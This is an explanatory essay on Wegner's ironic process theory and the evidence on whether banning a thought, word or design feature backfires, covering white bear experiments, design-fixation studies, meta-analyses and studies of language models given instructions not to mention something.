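# Telling people or language models not to use an example: ironic process theory and the evidence

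## What it would mean for a ban to backfire

The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed ironic process theory in 1994 to explain why trying not to think of something can keep it easily accessible in the mind. The standard illustration is a person who is told not to think about a white bear and promptly thinks of one. Similar questions arise about designers who are shown an example and told not to copy it, and about language models, the programs behind chatbots, when a user tells them not to mention something.

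Suppose a client asks a designer for a spill-proof coffee cup, shows a sample cup with a straw, and says the new cup must not have one. The designer then draws a cup with a straw. In *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, Smith describes a real experiment with a similar result, in which engineering students put straws in their designs after an explicit warning against them. One drawing can't establish whether the client's instruction backfired, because it doesn't show what the designer would have drawn if the client had shown the sample without mentioning straws, or had not shown it at all.

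A ban here means any instruction not to think of, mention or use something. The client's instruction is a ban, and the straw is its target. The ban may work fully, so that straws appear in designs no more often than if nobody had mentioned them. It may work partly, so that the sample still leads some designers to include a straw, but fewer than it would have without the ban. This remaining effect is leftover influence. Or the ban may make a straw more likely than it would have been without the ban. Only this last outcome, called an ironic effect, counts as backfiring.

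Wegner did not think that bans usually backfire. In his review of the field, *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, Wegner (2009) judged successful control to be far more common than ironic error, and noted that experimenters often have to add time pressure or a second task to produce the errors. In *Following the wrong footsteps*, Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) found that non-experts working on a design problem in the laboratory tended to follow examples even when these contained inappropriate elements, and that instructions meant to counter this reduced the copying.

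### Three comparisons

Much depends on what "without the ban" means, since there is more than one way to take a ban away.

In a no-mention baseline, the designers get only the problem, and nobody names or shows them the target. Some will think of a straw anyway, since it is a sensible way to drink from a closed cup, and the baseline measures how many do. In a mention-only control, the designers see the sample cup, but the client neither forbids nor requests a straw. In a told-to-use comparison, they see the sample and the client asks for a straw.

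The figures below are invented. Four groups of 100 designers each work on the cup.

| Group | What the designers receive | Designers who use a straw (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No-mention baseline | The problem | 10 |
| Mention-only control | The problem and the sample cup | 40 |
| Ban | The problem, the sample cup and an instruction not to use a straw | 30 |
| Told-to-use comparison | The problem, the sample cup and a request for a straw | 90 |

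Beside the no-mention baseline the ban looks harmful, because three times as many designers used a straw. But the two groups differ in two respects, the sample and the ban, and the gap of 20 mixes the effects of both. The mention-only control separates them:

30 − 10 = (40 − 10) + (30 − 40)

Showing the cup added 30 straws, and the ban then took 10 away, so the ban helped by removing a third of the sample's influence. The ban would have had an ironic effect relative to the mention-only control only if the banned group had more than 40 straws. With 55, for instance, the ban would have added 15 straws to those the sample caused.

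Real groups also vary by chance, so 41 would not be enough. With 100 designers in each group, the banned group would need about 54 straws for the rise from 40 to be significant on a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real difference. On the same test, the difference between 10 and 30 is significant, but the difference between 40 and 30 is not. A researcher with these data could therefore correctly report a significant difference in the comparison that makes the ban look bad and no significant difference in the one that shows its benefit.

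A well-known experiment has a similar difficulty. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, asked students to invent creatures for another planet. Most of the students first saw three sample creatures, all with four legs, antennae and a tail. These features appeared at an average rate of 16% among students who saw no samples, 25% among those who only saw the samples, 33% among those who were also told that their creatures should be as different as possible from the samples, and 44% among those who were instead told that similar ideas would be preferable. The rise from 25% to 33% is in the direction of an ironic effect, but with 20 students in each group it was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the instruction to be different did harm and none that it helped. The gap between 16% and 33%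 was significant, but it combines the effect of seeing the samples with the effect of the instruction.

Which comparison matters also depends on the decision someone has to make. A client who hasn't shown anybody the sample should compare 10 with 30 and not show it, but if the designers have already seen it, the client should compare 40 with 30 and issue the ban.

The comparison changes when only the ban mentions the target. Suppose there is no sample, and the client says unprompted that the cup must not have a straw. Without that sentence, nothing would mention a straw, so the ban should now be compared with the no-mention baseline. If 30 designers used a straw after hearing the remark and 10 did so without hearing it, the client would have done better to say nothing. The harm might still have come from mentioning a straw rather than from prohibiting it. Testing that would require a mention-only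 control, such as a remark that some cups have straws. Many instructions to language models likewise ban something that the rest of the request would not have brought up.

The standard white bear experiment includes a mention-only control, a group that knows the target thought but isn't told to suppress it. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, describes all participants as having to signal when the target thought occurs, while only one group has to suppress it.

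Comparing a ban with a request to use the example sets a much higher bar for backfiring. In the cup example, a ban could raise the number of straws from 40 to 55, a clear ironic effect, and still fall far short of the 90 that a request produces, so falling short of a request shows very little. It is striking when a ban exceeds a request, and Wegner reports such a case. Under time pressure, people blurted out a word more often when they were trying to suppress it than when they were told to concentrate on it.

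### Thoughts, words and features

The white bear is a forbidden thought, the straw is a forbidden design feature, and users of language models usually forbid a word or a topic. Complying means something different in each case, so findings about one do not automatically apply to the others.

A ban on a thought is the strictest kind of ban, because anyone who checks whether they are obeying it has to recall the forbidden thought, which breaks the ban. Other people can't observe the breach, so experimenters ask people to report their thoughts or indirectly measure accessibility, which is how readily an idea comes to mind. One method is to time how long people take to name the colour a word is printed in, since they are slower when the word's meaning draws their attention. Self-reports are quite open to interpretation. Niczyporuk points out that it is unclear whether a thought about the bear's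 teeth counts, or whether a fleeting thought about the instruction does.

A ban on a word requires less than a ban on a thought. A dinner guest who has resolved not to mention the host's divorce can think about it all evening and still comply. But the forbidden content can come out without the forbidden word. Wegner describes an experiment in which a speaker could see two triangles and the listener could see only the smaller one. Speakers told to conceal the larger triangle became more likely to call the other a "small triangle", which revealed that there was a larger one. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a language model has to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The model may never produce the word "knife" and still fill the description with cutting boards and chopping. That output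 obeys a ban on the word, but whether it obeys a ban on the subject is a matter of judgement.

A ban on a feature applies to the finished product, not to what its maker thinks about. A designer may think about straws for an hour, perhaps in order to avoid them, and then draw a cup without one. Evidence that a ban keeps designers thinking about straws therefore doesn't establish that they will draw them. Counting features also takes judgment, because somebody has to decide whether a thin tube in a sketch is a straw. In the experiments on imaginary creatures and toys, Smith and colleagues had a second person score designs independently to see how far two judges agreed. People also come up with features on their own. Many real animals have tails, and so did 16% of the creatures designed by students who had seen no samples. Without a no-mention baseline, a researcher would count tails that people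 would have drawn anyway as copying.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "she drank her coffee through a", the token "straw" might get a probability of 0.9 and "tube" a probability of 0.02 (again, invented figures). The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, once for each token in the answer.

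If a word X consists of several tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, its probability after a text c is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each calculated with the earlier parts in place:

P(X | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × …

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) avoided this complication in *Don't Think of the White Bear* by forbidding only single-token words. Measuring probabilities lets a researcher detect effects that don't appear in the finished text. For example, a ban could raise a word's probability from 1% to 3%, but software that always picks the most probable token might still never produce the word.

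A model starts from a prompt, which contains the user's request and any instructions. It computes each token of its answer from the prompt and the tokens it has already written, so an instruction not to mention knives is still present, word for word, when the model reaches the 300th token.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then adjusts one layer at a time. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, attention gives a weight to every earlier token and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. A layer has many attention units, called heads, which weigh the text differently. One head may draw mostly on the word "knives" while another draws on the "not" before it.

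A ban that names its target puts the target into the text that the model works from. The intuitive reason to expect a backfire, according to Mann and colleagues, is that a model has to activate some internal representation of a concept to follow an instruction about it, and this activation could make the concept more likely to appear. The presence of the name doesn't by itself show that this happens, because a model also needs some representation of a forbidden word to treat it differently from other words, and it can use that representation to lower the word's probability. Mann and colleagues point to an attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model, that reduces the probability of forbidden tokens.

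Counts of actual outputs support the same point. Ramnauth and Scassellati gave prompts about 17 kinds of concept to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. The concept appeared by name in 48.3% of outputs when the prompt requested it, in 10% when the prompt left it out, and in none when the prompt banned it. The request and the ban both named the concept, but they produced the highest and lowest rates. The zero may partly reflect the study's methods, which exclude outputs that broke the ban from the analyses of banned prompts.

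The choice of comparison matters here as much as it does for the cup. Ramnauth and Scassellati wrote that a full white bear effect would require a concept to be easier to detect inside the model after a ban than after a mention without one. But in their "mention" prompt they asked the model to include the concept, so they were comparing a ban with an instruction to use it. A model could fail that test and still show an ironic effect compared with a neutral mention. Mann and colleagues ran some prompts without a ban, but their main measure of "rebound" compares a prompt containing a ban with other such prompts in which long filler text follows the instruction. It measures how the ban's influence changes with distance, so the score could be high even if the ban lowered the word's probability at every distance.

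## Wegner's theory of why suppressed thoughts return

Someone trying not to think about a white bear has to keep track of what to avoid, or the thought could return unchecked. Wegner built ironic process theory around this difficulty. He argued in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) that trying to control one's own mind starts two processes. An operating process searches for mental contents that fit the state the person wants. A monitoring process searches for contents that don't fit it, which would show that the operating process is needed.

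### The operating and monitoring processes

In suppression, any thought except the white bear will do, so the operating process deliberately searches for something else to think about, such as the lamp on the desk or tonight's dinner. People are aware of this search, it takes effort, and a distraction can easily end it. Wegner's 1997 book chapter *Why the Mind Wanders* describes the monitoring process as unconscious and less demanding. It checks for any sign of the bear in memories and perceptions that haven't yet reached awareness, and restarts the operating process when it finds one. It runs for as long as the person intends to suppress the thought, even when their effort weakens.

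Wegner's distinctive claim is that the monitor helps to cause the failures it detects. Searching for the bear makes the bear more accessible, much as reading the word "bear" would. A thermostat also has one part that changes the temperature of a room, the heater, and another that checks it, the thermometer, but the thermometer doesn't make the room colder. In 2009 Wegner contrasted his monitor's active search with the passive monitors of earlier theories.

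Smart and Wegner (1996), in *Strength of Will*, supported the claim with an experiment by McFall (1970), who asked some smokers to count the cigarettes they smoked and others to count the times they thought of smoking but didn't. Those who counted cigarettes came to smoke more, and the others came to smoke less, so watching for a behaviour can apparently encourage it. But these smokers were counting deliberately, and Smart and Wegner expected unconscious monitoring to have a somewhat weaker effect. The experiment also doesn't show whether people who suppress a thought monitor for it without knowing.

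Wegner also looked for signs of a monitor in the brain. When people make a mistake in a reaction-time test, electrodes on the scalp pick up a sharp change in voltage that peaks about a tenth of a second after the muscles start the wrong movement. The change is larger when people try to be accurate. This is reasonable evidence that the brain has a general way of detecting errors, but it doesn't show that looking out for an error makes the error more likely, because the signal comes after the error has begun.

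The theory also covers concentration, where the two searches swap targets. If a reader tries to keep looking at the full stop at the end of this sentence, the operating process searches for the dot, and the monitor searches for everything else, including noises in the next room and thoughts of lunch. Wegner expected ironic effects to be stronger in suppression because the monitor then has a single target. This makes its search more effective, and the target itself reminds the person what they are trying to do. In concentration, the extra accessibility is divided among everything other than the dot, so each item gets only a little.

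### With spare capacity, under load and after stopping

When a person has time and few distractions, the theory predicts that the operating process will dominate and fill the mind with other thoughts, so suppression will mostly work. Wegner still expected the bear to come to mind now and then, because the monitor never stops.

Cognitive load is any second demand on mental capacity, such as remembering a number or having to answer quickly. It weakens the operating process, which needs a lot of capacity, but hardly affects the monitor, which needs little. The thought of the bear is then as accessible as before, but fewer other thoughts displace it. Wegner predicts that this causes immediate enhancement, an ironic effect that occurs while the person is still trying to suppress the thought.

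A weakened operating process can't produce this effect alone. If load only stopped people from distracting themselves, they would think of the bear about as often as if they had never tried to avoid it. To explain why they think of it more often, Wegner needs the monitor itself to make the thought more accessible.

Wegner used this reasoning to interpret a 1993 experiment with Erber and Zanakos. Participants spent five minutes writing about a personal success or failure, and then either thought about the episode or tried not to. As they did so, they held a two-digit or five-digit number in memory and pressed keys to show whether words on a screen were red or blue. Participants who concentrated on the episode while remembering five digits responded more slowly to unrelated words than to the matching word, "success" or "failure", which suggests that the unrelated words had become more accessible.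 Wegner pointed out that if the load had simply made people forget their instructions, the two kinds of words should have been equally accessible. The result is good evidence for a reversal, but it may not be dependable. A similar experiment by Wegner and Erber in 1992 found no such effect of concentration, and Wegner acknowledged that the theory predicts at least a small one.

The theory's account of concentration also explains how banning a word can produce more of it than requesting it does. Under load, the operating process fails both in people suppressing the word and in people concentrating on it. The monitor then makes the word more accessible to those suppressing it, but draws those concentrating on it towards everything else. The gap between the two groups therefore overstates the effect of the ban, and in principle could come entirely from the people who were concentrating.

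*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) defines immediate enhancement by comparing people told to suppress a thought with people told to concentrate on it. The meta-analysis found the effect only in studies that imposed a cognitive load, as the theory predicts. Because the comparison is with people concentrating on the thought, the finding can't show whether suppressing a thought under load is worse than leaving it alone.

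Rebound is an ironic effect that appears after a person stops suppressing a thought. The monitor has been making the target more accessible, and once the effort ends nothing holds it back, so the thought should return easily. Wang and colleagues expected rebound whether or not people had been under load, but for different reasons. They reasoned that the target is still highly accessible after suppression under load. For suppression without load, they relied on an older idea that the distractions people used have become reminders of the target.

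### Two other explanations of rebound

That older idea is the distracter-association account, which Wegner and colleagues proposed in 1987. In a 2000 review called *Thought Suppression*, Wenzlaff and Wegner compared it with ironic process theory and a third explanation, goal interruption.

Suppose a person avoids thinking about the white bear by thinking about the computer on the desk. The computer becomes linked with the bear in memory, so when the suppression ends, seeing the computer brings back the thought of the bear. After several minutes of looking for distractions, much of the room may remind the person of the bear.

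This account explains why a thought might return long after the effort to suppress it ends. Wegner's 2009 review cites cases in which suppressed thoughts came back for days. The extra accessibility left by a monitor would probably fade sooner, but an association can last as long as the memory does. The account also predicts weaker rebound in a different room, which has fewer reminders, and in people who stick to one distraction, because they create only one reminder.

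The effects of load are harder for this account to explain. People under load have trouble finding distractions, so they should form fewer associations and show less rebound, but Wang and colleagues found rebound both with and without load. The account also doesn't explain why a distraction would become linked with the bear. For that to happen, the bear must be in mind at some level while the person is thinking about the computer. An unconscious monitor would keep it there, so the two accounts may work better together than as rivals.

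The goal interruption explanation assumes that unfinished tasks stay on people's minds. Suppression is hard to finish, because someone who has not thought of a bear for five minutes may still think of one in the sixth. Every intrusion is a failure, and the person still has not finished the task when the experimenter ends the session. The goal therefore stays active, which keeps the suppressed thought active too.

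On this view, a suppressed thought could return even with no reminders around. People who felt they had failed should have more rebound than people who felt they had succeeded, even if both used the same distractions. The account also allows for intrusions during suppression, since the goal is unmet then too.

But concentration has no natural end either. People who try to think only of a white bear also fail repeatedly, and the experimenter interrupts them too, so an unmet goal doesn't obviously explain why suppression should leave the thought more accessible than concentration does. It is also unclear why the goal should persist in the usual test of rebound, where the experimenter seems to cancel it by asking people who have been suppressing the thought to think about it. Finally, goal interruption gives no particular reason why a few seconds of time pressure should make a forbidden word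 more accessible than usual, while ironic process theory does.

### Objections to the theory

Wegner applied the theory widely. In the 1997 chapter he used it to explain slips of the tongue and sexist remarks, and he suggested that it might help explain phobias, insomnia, depression and overeating. Smart and Wegner argued that a monitor makes it harder to give up smoking, because it searches for thoughts of cigarettes, and also harder to take up smoking, because it then searches for lapses into not smoking. Wegner even had two explanations for a mind that stays fixed on one thing. Either the person has given up control, so neither process is running, or the person is trying hard to avoid the thought and the monitor has taken over.

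The theory can look impossible to refute because success can be attributed to a strong operating process and failure to an exposed monitor. Mental load should predict which outcome occurs, but Wegner allowed that constant suppression may itself create load. A defender could then explain an ironic effect in people who had no other task. If no effect appeared under load, the defender could say that the load was too light, or that the participants were unusually good at mental control, as Wegner believed people who respond to hypnotic suggestion can be.

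The theory can still be tested when researchers set the load themselves, because it predicts that the same instruction should help people who have time and harm people who don't. Wang and colleagues criticized two earlier meta-analyses for not separating studies with a load from studies without one. Those analyses had found that people had the target thought less often while suppressing it than while concentrating on it. The criticism is fair, because Wegner had named load as a condition in 1994, before either analysis. It would be less convincing if supporters kept adding conditions after disappointing results.

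The theory is also vague about when monitoring stops. Smart and Wegner wrote that the monitor runs as long as the intention to control is in effect. If so, it should switch off when the experimenter says that suppression is over, so it can't cause rebound. Wegner could answer that the target stays accessible for a while after the monitor stops, or that some people go on avoiding the bear without being asked to. A researcher can't tell which explanation is right by only counting thoughts of the bear after the suppression period.

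Smart and Wegner suspected that monitoring can end once a method of control has become so automatic through practice that distractions no longer disturb it. This might explain why someone who quit smoking twenty years ago can sit through a stressful dinner without thinking of cigarettes. But their suggestion doesn't resolve the difficulty about rebound, which concerns people who have just stopped trying to control their thoughts.

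Motivation has a small part in the theory. A person either intends to suppress a thought or doesn't, and Wegner left it unclear what happens when someone badly wants to suppress it. Greater determination might strengthen the operating process, the monitor or both, and the two have opposite effects. Smart and Wegner treated strength of will more as an ability than a desire. They equated it with the strength of the operating process, which they thought people could improve by choosing a better strategy or practising it.

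Liberman and Förster (2000) explained rebound in terms of motivation. They argued that when people notice a thought is hard to suppress, they conclude that they must want to think about it, which makes it more accessible. In *Suppressing Thoughts of Evaluation*, Slepian, Oikawa and Smyth (2014) extended the argument to the period of suppression itself, proposing that ironic effects should shrink when people can blame their difficulty on something outside themselves. Ironic process theory gives no obvious reason to expect this, since blaming a noisy room for an intrusion doesn't free mental capacity, and the noise itself should make intrusions more likely. Wegner wrote in 2009 that relaxing excessive striving for control showed promise against ironic effects, but that advice concerns how hard people try, whereas Liberman and Förster's explanation concerns what people infer from the difficulty.

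### What the theory implies for a banned example

The predictions in this part follow from the theory, but Wegner doesn't make them in the works discussed here. The closest study he describes is one he ran with Erber and Bowman in 1994. Participants completed sentences such as "Women who go out with lots of men are…", where they might say "popular" or, in a sexist completion, "cheap". The researchers told one group to try not to be sexist and gave another group no special instruction. The group told not to be sexist gave fewer sexist completions than the other group when participants had up to ten seconds for each answer, but significantly more when they had to answer at once. The pattern was the same for men and women, and for people with more and less sexist attitudes.

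The theory predicts this reversal, which occurred in a task where people had to produce something. But the comparison group's instructions didn't mention sexism, so the mention alone might have brought sexist answers to mind, which only people with time to think could reject.

The designers who saw a sample cup with a straw and were told not to use straws can be compared with a mention-only control group, which saw the sample without a ban. When the client forbids straws, the operating process should search for other ways to drink, while the monitor watches for straws and keeps them accessible. With plenty of time, the ban should reduce copying. Under time pressure, or with a number to remember, designers given the ban should copy more than they would with time to spare, and more than an equally hurried control group. The invented figures below, for groups of 100 designers, fit this prediction.

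| What the designers receive | Straws with plenty of time (invented) | Straws when hurried (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The sample cup, no ban | 40 | 45 |
| The sample cup and a ban | 30 | 55 |

With the ban, designers draw 10 fewer straws when they have time and 10 more when they are hurried. A rise in copying under load would not be enough to support the theory. If the hurried designers with a ban had drawn 42 straws instead of 55, copying would have risen from 30 to 42, but the ban would still have prevented 3 of the 45 straws that hurried designers drew without it. At 45, the ban would have had no effect, and only a figure reliably above 45 would require something like a monitor to explain it.

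The effect could be weaker when designing a cup than when blurting out a word, because a designer can notice the straw in a sketch and rub it out. Hurry would interfere with this check too, but a missed check only lets through straws the designer had already thought of, so it could raise copying only to the level of the group without a ban. However, inventing something is itself demanding, so a supporter of the theory might expect a ban to increase copying even when nobody is in a rush, though the theory doesn't specify how demanding the task would have to be.

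The wording of the ban should matter too. Wegner noted in 2009 that people can forget many items at once with some success, and he suggested that having many things to monitor weakens the ironic effect. If he was right, "no straws" should be more likely to backfire than "make it different from the sample", which gives the monitor a dozen features to check. Asking for a spout should be safer than either. Wang and colleagues argue similarly that a single assigned distraction reduces ironic effects in thought suppression because it gives people something to approach instead of something to avoid.

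The three explanations of rebound make different predictions about the designer's next job, when the client has no objection to straws. Ironic process theory predicts that the designer will use more straws than designers who saw the sample but were never told to avoid straws, at least while straws still come to mind easily. If distracter associations cause rebound, it should depend on reminders, so a designer who used a spout on the first cup might think of straws whenever a spout comes up. Goal interruption predicts little or no rebound, because a designer who has handed in a cup without a straw has finished the task, unlike a person avoiding thoughts of a white bear.

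## Experiments on people told not to think of something

Wegner, Schneider, Carter and White published the best-known experiment on ironic effects in *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* in 1987, seven years before ironic process theory. They explained the result by distracter associations.

### The white bear and the red Volkswagen

Students first practised saying aloud whatever came into their heads. For the next five minutes they kept talking while one group tried not to think of a white bear and the other tried to think of one. Everyone rang a bell whenever they mentioned or thought of the bear. The groups then swapped instructions for another five minutes.

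The students who began by suppressing the thought still had it more than once a minute on average. That was less often than the students who were trying to think of the bear, although people often cite the result as proof that suppression fails. Hardly anyone would think of a white bear five times in five minutes without being prompted, so the students surely thought of it more than they would have if no one had mentioned it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of naming the bear, or from the effect of the bell, which also reminded them of it.

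In the second period, the students who had been suppressing the thought were told to think about the bear. They did so more often than the other group had when told to think about it from the start. This is the original rebound effect. Both groups were trying to think of a bear when these thoughts were counted, so the result shows that earlier suppression increased deliberate thoughts of the bear, but not that the thought would have returned on its own.

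A second experiment repeated these findings and added a group who were told to think of a red Volkswagen if the bear came to mind while they were suppressing it. When these students later tried to think of the bear, they thought of it less than students who had suppressed it without this instruction. The distracter-association account predicts this result, because there was no Volkswagen in the laboratory to remind them of the bear. Another possible explanation is that students with a car to think about may have felt that they were succeeding, which would also weaken rebound if an unmet goal causes it. Wang and colleagues regard such instructions as closer to concentration than to suppression, and left studies of them out of their meta-analysis.

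Having to ring a bell for a thought may help keep it in mind. Wegner, Shortt, Blake and Page avoided this problem in 1990 by measuring skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly with excitement. Wegner reports that people suppressing exciting thoughts, such as thoughts of sex, reacted about as strongly as people deliberately thinking them. The bell therefore can't be the only reason suppression is difficult. But a skin reaction doesn't identify a thought, and people who have just been told not to think about sex may sweat a little from embarrassment.

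### Forbidden words under load

In *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts*, Wegner and Erber (1992) tested thought suppression under cognitive load, using two tasks that don't require people to report their own thoughts. In the first, each person tried either to avoid thinking of a word, such as "house", or to concentrate on it. They then responded to a series of prompts with whatever word each one brought to mind. Some prompts were related to the target word, such as "home" for "house", and others were unrelated, such as "adult". Some people had to answer quickly.

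Among the people in a hurry, those suppressing "house" gave it as their answer to "home" more often than those concentrating on it. They also gave it more often than people who were suppressing it without time pressure. Everyone in this second comparison was suppressing the word, so the result doesn't depend on how well people concentrate under time pressure. The experiment had no hurried group told neither to suppress "house" nor to concentrate on it. "House" is an obvious reply to "home", and people short of time tend to give obvious replies, so hurry alone could explain some of the increase. But hurry alone should have pushed the people concentrating on "house" towards it at least as strongly, and they gave it less often.

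The second experiment measured how accessible a word was by how much it slowed colour naming. People named the colours of words on a screen while either suppressing a target word or concentrating on it. They also had to remember a number, which had nine digits in the high-load condition. The target word slowed them only when they were suppressing it under high load. General slowness under load can't explain this, because when the target was "house", they took longer over it than over unrelated words. They also took longer over "house" than over "home". If the whole idea of somewhere to live had become more accessible, "home" should have slowed them too, so the result fits a monitor that searches for one particular item.

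Surprise is unlikely to explain the delay. Someone trying not to think of a house might falter when the word "house" appears, even if they hadn't been about to think of it. But people suppressing the word under low load would then have faltered too, and they didn't. Wegner's 1993 experiment with Erber and Zanakos, in which people suppressed a memory of a success or failure, also suggested that the target of suppression becomes more accessible under load.

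### Changing the comparison group

In 1991, Clark, Ball and Pape objected to the order of events in the white bear experiment. The students who showed rebound were in their second five-minute period of managing their thoughts, but they were compared with students in their first. Tiredness or practice at noticing the bear might explain the difference.

Many researchers avoided this problem by having one group suppress the thought and then concentrate on it, while the other group concentrated on it twice. They looked for rebound by comparing the two groups' second periods. But the comparison group has already spent five minutes on white bears by then and has to continue for five more. If these people run out of things to think about bears, the group that started by suppressing will have more thoughts about bears even if suppression had no effect. Other researchers dropped the comparison group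 and compared each person's thoughts before and after suppression, which brings back the original problem of order.

A mention-only control avoids most of these difficulties. Slepian and colleagues chose one because people asked to concentrate on something will obviously report thinking about it more. They told 32 students to spend five minutes thinking about anything they liked. Half the students were told to avoid thoughts of evaluation, whatever that meant to them, and to make a mark each time one occurred. The other half were told only to make the marks. Students told to avoid the thoughts averaged 9.5 marks and the others averaged 4.8, a statistically significant difference.

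This is immediate enhancement relative to a mention-only control, and nobody had a second task. The result fits poorly with Wegner's theory, under which suppression should mostly work in these conditions. The experiment was small, though, and the counts varied widely among the students given the ban, so a few of them may have produced much of the difference. "Evaluation" is also a vague target, and a student anxious to avoid it may count more thoughts as being about it.

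In Slepian and colleagues' second experiment, 30 other students tried to suppress thoughts of evaluation. The researchers told some of them that any difficulty would come from wanting to think about evaluation, and told the rest that it would come from the situation. The first group reported an average of 9.0 such thoughts and the second 5.1, about as many as students without a ban had reported in the first experiment. The third experiment added a memory load and a colour-naming task that stressed speed and accuracy, so that it felt like a test. Suppressing thoughts of evaluation didn't make them more accessible, and the researchers argue that people could blame the test for any that intruded. If they are right, a memory load doesn't guarantee an ironic effect, and how people explain an intruding thought can matter as much as how busy they are.

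*Suppression of obsession-like thoughts in nonclinical individuals* (Purdon and Clark, 2001), a larger experiment, found that suppressing a neutral, positive or obsessional thought didn't make it more frequent. Purdon and Clark randomly assigned 219 people to suppress or not to suppress one of these kinds of thought, then, in a second period, told everyone not to suppress it. This design is close to ideal for detecting rebound, because nobody had to concentrate on the target and everyone went through the same number of periods. People who had suppressed obsessional thoughts felt more discomfort and were in a worse mood than people who had suppressed the other kinds, but obsessional thoughts are unpleasant anyway, so this comparison can't show that suppression caused the difference.

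In a mention-only control like this one, people must watch for thoughts of evaluation so they can record them, and according to Wegner's theory, watching for a thought makes it more accessible. The control group may therefore have a milder form of the same problem. If so, the comparison understates how much a ban harms someone who would otherwise not have been watching for the thought.

### The meta-analyses

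Three meta-analyses have combined the results of such experiments. In the earliest, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (2001), Abramowitz, Tolin and Street found a small to moderate rebound that varied with the kind of thought and how researchers measured its frequency. According to *Emotion Regulation*, a textbook chapter, the meta-analysis covered 28 studies and found that target thoughts became less frequent during suppression. Rebound was no larger in people with a clinical diagnosis, though only a few of the studies included such people.

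*Psychopathology and thought suppression* (Magee, Harden and Teachman, 2012) examined thought suppression in people with psychological disorders. Suppressed thoughts recurred somewhat less for people with symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder than for people without a disorder, although such differences were typically small. One might expect the opposite, because people with these symptoms are troubled by recurring unwanted thoughts.

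Wang and colleagues combined 83 results from 31 studies published between 1987 and 2015. They expressed each result as d, which is the suppressing group's average minus the concentrating group's average, divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ. A negative d means people suppressing the target thought of it less, or found it less accessible, than people concentrating on it.

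| When researchers measured the thought | Results | People | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | 1,537 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, with load | 7 | 355 | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression, all studies | 41 | 1,636 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |
| After suppression under load | 3 | 81 | 0.08 | −0.75 to 0.90 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1.38 means the average person suppressing a thought scores below about 92% of the people concentrating on it. That difference is very large, but it is easy to think of a white bear less often than people who are trying to think of one. A d of 0.34 means that, under load, the average person suppressing the thought scores above about 63% of those concentrating on it. A d of 0.19 is an even smaller difference.

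The finding about load fits Wegner's theory, but only 7 of the 42 results during suppression came from people under load. The loads varied and included hurried word association, memorizing digits and enduring pain. Few of these experiments tested the same people, or comparable groups, with and without a load, so the meta-analysis mostly compares studies that used a load with separate studies that didn't.

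Those sets of studies also differed in how they measured thoughts. Wang and colleagues point out that the experiments that found an ironic effect under load mostly used indirect measures such as colour naming, and that the only one that didn't find it relied on people's own reports. People concentrating on a bear will report it again and again, so people suppressing it can easily report it less often. Concentrating on a word may not slow colour naming as much. People suppressing a thought may also leave out some lapses to look obedient, which would make suppression seem more successful than it was. Some of the gap between −1.38 and 0.34 may therefore come from the measure rather than the load. Wegner and Erber's experiments are better evidence about the effect of load, because they varied the load and kept the measure the same.

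Rebound is on weaker ground. Small studies give erratic results, and if journals favour striking ones, the small studies that get published will tend to exaggerate. One way to check for this is to fit a curve to all the results:

d = b₀ + b₁ × SE²

SE is the standard error of each result, which is smaller in larger studies, so b₀ estimates what an infinitely large study would find. For rebound, Wang and colleagues' estimate was −0.07, which doesn't differ significantly from zero. A version that uses SE instead of SE² gave −0.18, a small effect in the opposite direction. Even before correction, the 38 rebound results from studies without a load average only 0.03 when weighted strictly by precision. The 0.19 figure comes from a method that gives small studies relatively more weight, which is reasonable when studies differ as much as these do.

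Wang and colleagues warn that the corrections are unreliable when results vary this much, so the corrections don't prove that rebound is an illusion. They call for large replications in several laboratories, with the analysis fixed in advance. The finding that suppression works without a cognitive load is more robust. The same correction shrinks the effect from −1.38 to −0.53, which is still a clear reduction compared with concentrating.

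The figure for rebound after suppression under load comes from 81 people, and its confidence interval includes large effects in either direction. Three results like these can't refute the distracter-association account's prediction of less rebound under load.

The evidence Wang and colleagues reviewed doesn't establish their conclusion that suppression also seems harmful in the long term because people who suppress a thought end up more preoccupied with it than people who never suppressed it. In most of the designs they included, the comparison group had been concentrating on the thought, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how long rebound lasts beyond the first ten minutes. They add that laboratory bans may produce larger ironic effects than private resolutions do, because some people react to an instruction by wanting to do the opposite.

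### Experiments on stopping a memory

The neuroscientist Michael Anderson and his colleagues study suppression with a different task, and they usually find forgetting where Wegner's theory would suggest rebound. Wolsink et al. (2026) describe the task, called think/no-think, which Anderson and Green introduced in a 2001 paper. People learn pairs of words, such as "waffle" and "maple". They then see "waffle" and either think of "maple" or try to keep it out of mind. Finally, they see "waffle" again and try to recall "maple". People typically recall the suppressed words less well than baseline words, which they learned but neither practised nor suppressed.

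The baseline words work much like a mention-only control, so the comparison is a fair test of whether suppression backfires afterwards. It usually doesn't, although the forgetting is modest. *Suppression-induced forgetting on a free-association test*, by Hertel, Large and colleagues, addresses the concern that people might still think of "maple" but hold it back. It extended the finding to a test in which people say whatever a cue brings to mind. This is close to the task in which Wegner and Erber's participants blurted out "house", except that those participants were still under instruction not to think of the word.

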